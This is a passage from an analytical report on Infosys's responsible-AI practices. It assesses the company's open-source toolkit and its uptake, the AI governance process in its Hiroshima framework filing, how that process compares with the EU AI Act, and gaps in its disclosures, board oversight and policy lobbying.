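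Infosys also displays three endorsements from the launch announcement, which AIwire's *Infosys Launches Open-Source Responsible AI Toolkit* (2025) reproduces. Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said he was "very happy to learn" of the release and was sure that start-ups would benefit. Joshua Bamford of the British High Commission called the toolkit "a benchmark for technological excellence". Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, offered congratulations and praised open-source code in general, which Meta, as the maker of the open Llama models, had a commercial interest in promoting. All three endorsements are launch-day courtesies that mention no test or result, and only Bamford's makes a claim about the toolkit's quality.

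### Signs of use

Public interest has been modest. GitHub, which hosts the code, lets users "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit* showed 263 stars, 54 forks and 33 open issues, which are usually bug reports or requests. By May 2026, the latest count found, SourcePulse showed 274 stars. It recorded no new issues and one proposed code change in the previous 30 days, and the code had last been updated two months earlier.

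For comparison, IBM's AI Fairness 360 had 1,600 stars and 514 forks in 2022, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, had 1,200 stars and 280 forks. Both had been public for longer and came from companies better known among AI researchers.

Stars are a weak measure of use. A bank can copy the code and run it behind its own firewall without leaving a trace on GitHub, and someone can star a project and never open it. Hugging Face, another site where Infosys posted part of the toolkit, doesn't track downloads of it. Named users would be better evidence, but Infosys's product page doesn't list any. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools has an entry titled *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit*, where users can describe their experience, but it shows no submissions. The OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists.

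### Whether toolkits help

Researchers had doubts about this kind of product well before Infosys released one. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) found that AI ethics toolkits tend to frame the work of ethics as technical work. Several of the toolkits it covers are open-source code for developers or data scientists, although others are checklists, worksheets or policy guides. The criticism applies to the loan example, where an engineer can compute −0.15 in seconds, but deciding whether the bank should lend on different terms takes managers, lawyers and preferably some of the applicants.

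Company practice, at least, has improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In the early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did so on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe established procedures and wider use of toolkits. Some developers now test for fairness habitually, especially where their employer supports them in learning the tools.

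Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners still lack training and support, and companies struggle to fit general tools to particular products and industries. A broad toolkit like Infosys's faces this difficulty because a bank and an airline need different thresholds, banned topics and definitions of fairness.

There is still little evidence on whether the tools make AI systems better. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review excluded papers that tested tools without involving practitioners, such as purely technical benchmarks. But it suggests that researchers know much more about what developers say about these tools than about what changes when they use them. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the findings may not hold for Infosys, which is based in Bengaluru.

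### The value of open code

Even with these faults, the toolkit offers more than most corporate pledges on AI. With the passport problem, for example, a user can read the warning, change the line and run the check again, which isn't possible with a vision document. A small company with no budget for commercial guardrails can start from working code, and competitors can use any of it.

The release also does well on the three conditions set out earlier. Infosys apparently didn't have to publish the code, preparing it took staff time, and anyone can inspect it. But inspecting the code doesn't show whether Infosys uses it in its own projects.

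A free toolkit that needs this much setup may well lead to paid work for Infosys, whose product page offers help with integration and invites readers to "talk to our experts." Many open-source companies make money this way, and users who can set up the toolkit themselves lose nothing. The prospect of paid work also gives Infosys a reason to publish error rates. It could do so fairly easily by running the guardrails on a public collection of attacks and ordinary messages and posting the results next to the code.

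## What Infosys discloses about its own AI governance

The toolkit's code is public, but information about how Infosys governs its own AI projects has to come from the company, which provides it mainly in its answers to an international questionnaire and in its annual reports for the year to March 2026.

The questionnaire is the Hiroshima reporting framework, hosted by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It is named after the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme under which the G7 countries agreed in 2023 on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers, deployers and providers of AI use the framework to describe how they manage risk. They write their own answers to seven sets of questions, on subjects from testing and security to incidents and research.

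Infosys filed its answers for 2025. One online copy, dated 8 January 2026, covers the whole year. Infosys' other copy, dated 29 December 2025, is labelled as covering only the fourth quarter, though the answers appear to be the same.

### What the filing describes

Pieced together, the answers describe this route for an AI project:

1. The team classes the system as prohibited, high, limited or minimal risk.
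2. It completes an impact and risk assessment, which Infosys calls mandatory for every use case. The assessment includes checks on copyright and data privacy.
3. Testers attack the system, both by hand and with automated tools, which is known as red-teaming. The team logs the weaknesses in a risk register and deals with them before launch.
4. After launch, the team repeats tests for bias and attacks, and watches for drift, meaning a change in the data or the model that can make the system less accurate.
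5. If something goes wrong, the Responsible AI Office records the incident centrally, looks for the root cause and tracks the case until it is closed.

The Office also scans the market for newly discovered vulnerabilities, works out which projects are exposed and sends those teams a fix. This may be the most useful practice in the filing. Infosys runs thousands of AI systems that rely on a handful of outside models, so it can apply what it learns from one client's problem to many others, which a bank with two chatbots can't do alone.

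It is less clear how strictly Infosys applies the second step. In IBM's account, low-risk tools go straight through, so the "mandatory" assessment of a minor tool may take minutes, which would be reasonable. But Parekh's remark that people sometimes overlook the framework suggests that some projects miss even this brief assessment.

In one answer, Infosys says its AI systems "are trained on ethically sourced, licensed datasets", which is more than it can know. It may be able to vouch for the four small language models it has built itself, but it mostly builds on outside models, and it didn't choose their training data.

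### What the law already requires

The four risk levels are the ones the European Commission uses to explain the EU AI Act. Infosys describes minimal-risk systems as subject to "the least stringent regulatory requirements", which reads like a summary of a law rather than of the company's own policy.

The Act prohibits a tool that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A customer-service chatbot is limited-risk, so the main requirement is that people be told they are dealing with a machine. A spam filter is minimal-risk and is subject to almost no requirements under the Act.

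As of December 2026, only some of these rules apply. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but they fall mostly on the companies that make the models. The duty to tell people they are talking to AI has applied since August 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring until December 2027.

| Practice in the filing | What the EU AI Act requires | Other reasons to do it |
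|---|---|---|
| Four risk levels | The same levels, for systems within the Act's reach | None apparent outside the EU |
| Assessing every use case | Full risk management for high-risk systems only | ISO/IEC 42001, within the certificate's scope |
| Red-teaming before launch | Adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models; other tests for high-risk systems | Client demand |
| Central incident record | Makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to authorities | ISO/IEC 42001 requires records of failures and corrections |
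| External audits | An outside assessor for some high-risk systems | Infosys needs them to keep its certificate |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | Required | Client demand |

Assessing every use case goes further than the Act requires, though perhaps by less than it seems, because a company must look at each system anyway to decide which level it belongs to. Much of this practice also follows from Infosys's voluntary decision to seek the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the two shouldn't be counted as separate voluntary steps.

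Infosys may also do more than the law requires because its clients carry many of the legal duties. Under the Act, a company that commissions an AI system and puts it into use under its own name is the system's provider. If a retailer orders a tool for ranking applicants and runs it as its own, the main duties would normally fall on the retailer. Infosys would then do much of the work because its contract with the retailer required it.

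Infosys has a better claim to be going beyond the law because of where it does business. Its sustainability report for the year, *Unlock Value, Responsibly* (2026), attributes 56.1% of revenue to North America, 32.1% to Europe, 2.9% to India and 8.9% to the rest of the world. More than two-thirds of revenue comes from outside Europe, and the European share includes countries outside the EU, such as Britain. If Infosys applies the Act's levels to all of this work, it is extending European rules to many clients who don't have to follow them.

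The filing leaves this open, stating only that systems at Infosys "can be classified" into the four levels. Suppose an American insurer asks for software that detects frustration in its call-centre workers' voices. An EU employer generally couldn't use it, but an American one often could. If Infosys takes "prohibited" literally, it should refuse the job. One example of such a refusal would be better evidence of a voluntary commitment than the list of levels, but the filing doesn't contain one.

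Infosys' *ESG Databook 2025-26* lists 276,154 of the company's 328,594 permanent employees, or 84%, in India, so Indian law governs much of how Infosys can use AI on its own staff. India had no general AI law when Infosys filed, and the government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is binding, and the government published the rules for applying it in November 2025. An Indian employee whom an AI tool marks down for promotion might have a complaint about how the company used her data, but she would have no equivalent of the EU's high-risk rules to rely on. Infosys's own policy therefore matters more for her than for a colleague in Germany.

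### Where the answers stop

The framework's third set of questions is about transparency, and all five of Infosys' answers there defer to clients' contracts or project requirements.

In response to the first question, Infosys in effect says that it does not publish reports on what its systems can do, where they fail and how they performed in tests. It says the documents are on "internal portals and websites", where developers can see them if their role allows it. When asked whether it shows transparency in any other way, Infosys answers only "Yes, subject to client contractual agreements and project requirements" and names no method.

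Infosys sometimes understates what it discloses. When asked whether it discloses its privacy policies, it again points to client contracts, although its public website has a privacy statement. Whoever filled in the form seems to have used the contract phrase as a stock reply.

The same phrase is a more serious problem in the answer about telling people when they are dealing with AI. Infosys says it "advocates" such notices and uses visible labels and welcome messages, but that implementation depends on the client and the project. In the EU, the client can't simply opt out of this duty. Elsewhere, the answer means that the client decides whether people are told that an Infosys-built chatbot is AI.

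Infosys discloses even less about incidents. It shares information with internal bodies, clients and "regulatory partners" as it sees fit, and makes an incident public only when the law or a contract requires it. It doesn't say how many incidents, assessments, high-risk systems or rejected projects there have been. A question in the framework covers whether the company rewards people who report vulnerabilities responsibly. Infosys says it "encourages" them, but not whether it rewards them.

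People outside a project may also struggle to report a problem. The reporting channels in the filing are open to "all project stakeholders", which might not include a job applicant rejected by the software. Infosys's *Corporate governance* page describes a broader system that lets stakeholders "contest AI-driven outcomes", and its whistleblower policy is open to anyone with a stake in the company. But the applicant would first need to know that Infosys built the retailer's software, and the retailer has little reason to tell her.

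### Whether confidentiality is a good excuse

Infosys has fair reasons for some of the gaps in what it discloses. The systems it builds often belong to its clients, so it usually needs their permission to publish test results, whereas a company that makes and sells its own model can decide for itself. A bank, for example, wouldn't want its supplier to disclose that the bank's chatbot had leaked an account number. Publishing a red-team report could also help attackers.

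The reply works for details of particular projects but much less well for totals. Using invented figures, Infosys could report that it assessed 2,700 use cases last year, rated 150 high-risk, sent back 60, refused four and recorded 12 incidents. No reader could identify a client from that. If a total were so small that somebody might guess who was involved, Infosys could report "fewer than five".

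Infosys already publishes totals of this kind on other sensitive subjects. Its *Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report*, which Indian rules require of large listed companies, lists 28 customer complaints in the year to March 2026, down from 30 the year before. Eight were unresolved at the end of the year. These customers are the same businesses whose confidentiality supposedly prevents disclosure about AI. Employees filed 336 complaints, of which 73 were pending. The Databook also directs readers to the same report for the number of data breaches, which are as sensitive for a supplier and its clients as AI incidents.

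A more likely explanation is that regulators don't request the AI figures on their forms. The complaint numbers are public because one of those forms has a field for them.

A better argument against publishing incident counts is that readers would misuse them. A company that looks hard for problems finds more of them, as the Infosys Knowledge Institute suggested in its survey. If Infosys disclosed 40 incidents and a careless competitor disclosed three, the competitor would look safer. But this argument doesn't apply to the number of projects assessed, sent back or refused, which would, if anything, reflect well on a company whose checks work.

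Confidentiality also can't explain why Infosys discloses so little about the AI it uses itself. Infosys says a chatbot now answers employees' routine questions about legal compliance in minutes instead of several days, but it doesn't say how often the chatbot is wrong. A wrong answer about whether an employee may accept a client's gift could do real harm, and no client contract prevents Infosys from publishing the error rate.

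### Responsible AI in the annual reports

Infosys' *Intellectual Capital*, a chapter of the integrated annual report, lists "Responsible AI" as one of three material topics, meaning those important enough to the business or the people it affects to report on, but gives no further information on it. The chapter does report that Infosys holds or has applied for 973 patents, has delivered more than 400 generative-AI projects and leads 16 analysts' rankings in AI. It also reports that staff submitted 12,435 ideas to an internal innovation scheme, of which 2,429 were put into practice.

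Responsible AI isn't a material topic in the company's sustainability plan. When Infosys (2025) updated its goals for 2030, it settled on ten topics:

- climate change, water and waste;
- digital skills, inclusion, communities and employees' experience;
- corporate governance, data privacy and information management.

Infosys considered AI in choosing them. It gave two examples: the difficulty it faces in complying with new AI rules, and the opportunity to use generative AI in climate solutions. Neither is a harm that AI might do to people, although such harms are half of what this kind of assessment is meant to cover. The finished plan gives responsible AI one paragraph under corporate governance and sets no target for it, but it does set targets of 45% women in the workforce and a 90% cut in greenhouse gases from the company's own operations and purchased energy.

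The Databook's performance indicators include no AI measure. Infosys could add one without setting a demanding target, since some of its existing targets are below its latest results. For the year to March 2027, it aims for 90% satisfied customers, when the latest figure is 91%, and an employee satisfaction score of 75, when the latest is 79. Readers would still learn something from an equally modest AI goal, such as completing the assessment for 95% of use cases before launch.

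The sustainability report has a longer passage on responsible AI, which also appears on the company's website. It lists ten principles and eight safeguards, including limited access to sensitive AI applications, regular bias assessments, staff training and "measurement" of AI's contribution to environmental and social goals, but gives no figures for any of them. Infosys also says its vision is positioned as a company-wide framework, "indicating executive-level endorsement". This wording is strange because a company should know whether its executives endorsed its policy, and it reads like an outsider's summary of the 2023 vision document.

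### The board and the auditors

Infosys's board has a committee of three independent directors for environmental, social and governance matters. It meets every quarter, and the company ties part of its leaders' pay, including Parekh's, to performance on these matters. But the 2030 plan has no AI goal, so a failure of responsible AI seems unlikely to reduce his pay through this link.

A table in the business responsibility report lists the executive who carries out each main policy and the board committee that oversees it. The table covers the whistleblower, supplier, charitable-giving and sustainability policies, but not the AI policy. Parekh signed the report's opening statement as the director responsible. In it, he wrote about climate, skills and "rapid technological change" but didn't mention AI.

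The board may well still discuss AI risk, because the company's most important risks go to the board's Risk Management Committee every quarter and AI could easily be among them. But Infosys documents the path to the board only for data privacy, not for AI. The privacy structure has four levels: a council of staff from across the business, a council of department heads, a legal and risk council that includes the chief financial officer, and the Risk Management Committee, which an independent director chairs. A similar half-page chart for AI would show who can overrule a sales team that wants to launch.

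Deloitte Haskins & Sells, an Indian accounting firm, checks selected figures in Infosys's sustainability reports, but those reports contain no AI figures, so its assurance adds little here. The business responsibility report names the outside auditors for ten management standards, including those for quality, information security and privacy. The list omits ISO/IEC 42001, even though Infosys says elsewhere in the report that it has adopted the standard. This may be an oversight, but the list would have been an easy place to confirm who audits the AI management system now.

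The report does list two fines for the year, both over tax, totaling 2.7 million rupees (roughly $30,000). So Infosys reported no penalty connected with AI. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the year was free of AI incidents, because few regulators could yet have fined the company for one.

One question on the form is what share of revenue comes from products that carry information about safe and responsible use. The form allowed Infosys to avoid the subject by answering "Not applicable as Infosys is a B2B company", meaning that it sells to other businesses. But applicants, borrowers and airline passengers all use or face AI that one business built for another.

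### Policy work

Infosys discloses more about its work with governments than about its own projects. Its business responsibility report lists 12 areas of public policy in which it was active, nearly all related to AI. It met with the European Commission and Council about the AI Act and made submissions to them. It joined UK-India working groups on responsible AI, where it lists its open-source toolkit among its methods. It also took part in AISIC, an American consortium on AI safety, and worked with UNESCO and on the Hiroshima framework itself.

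Where the form has room for the positions it advocated, Infosys mostly lists only subjects, such as "EU AI Act", without saying whether it wanted the rules stricter, looser or later. Infosys says the information isn't public for nine of the 12 entries, several of which were closed-door meetings.

Infosys shared its expertise with NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, to help it develop the ability to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind Infosys's own certificate. NABCB needed advice from someone who had been through such an audit, and few Indian companies had. Still, Infosys was helping to shape a system that may later accredit its own auditor, so the advice it gave should be public.

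This work takes staff time, and better standards would help people who never deal with Infosys. A firm that makes frontier models may want lighter rules because it has to follow them, but Infosys sells help with compliance, so demanding rules can bring it business as well as costs. Its chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said in the sustainability report that this work enables governments and regulated companies to adopt AI "with greater confidence, transparency, and reduced risks", and these organisations also hire Infosys to install it.
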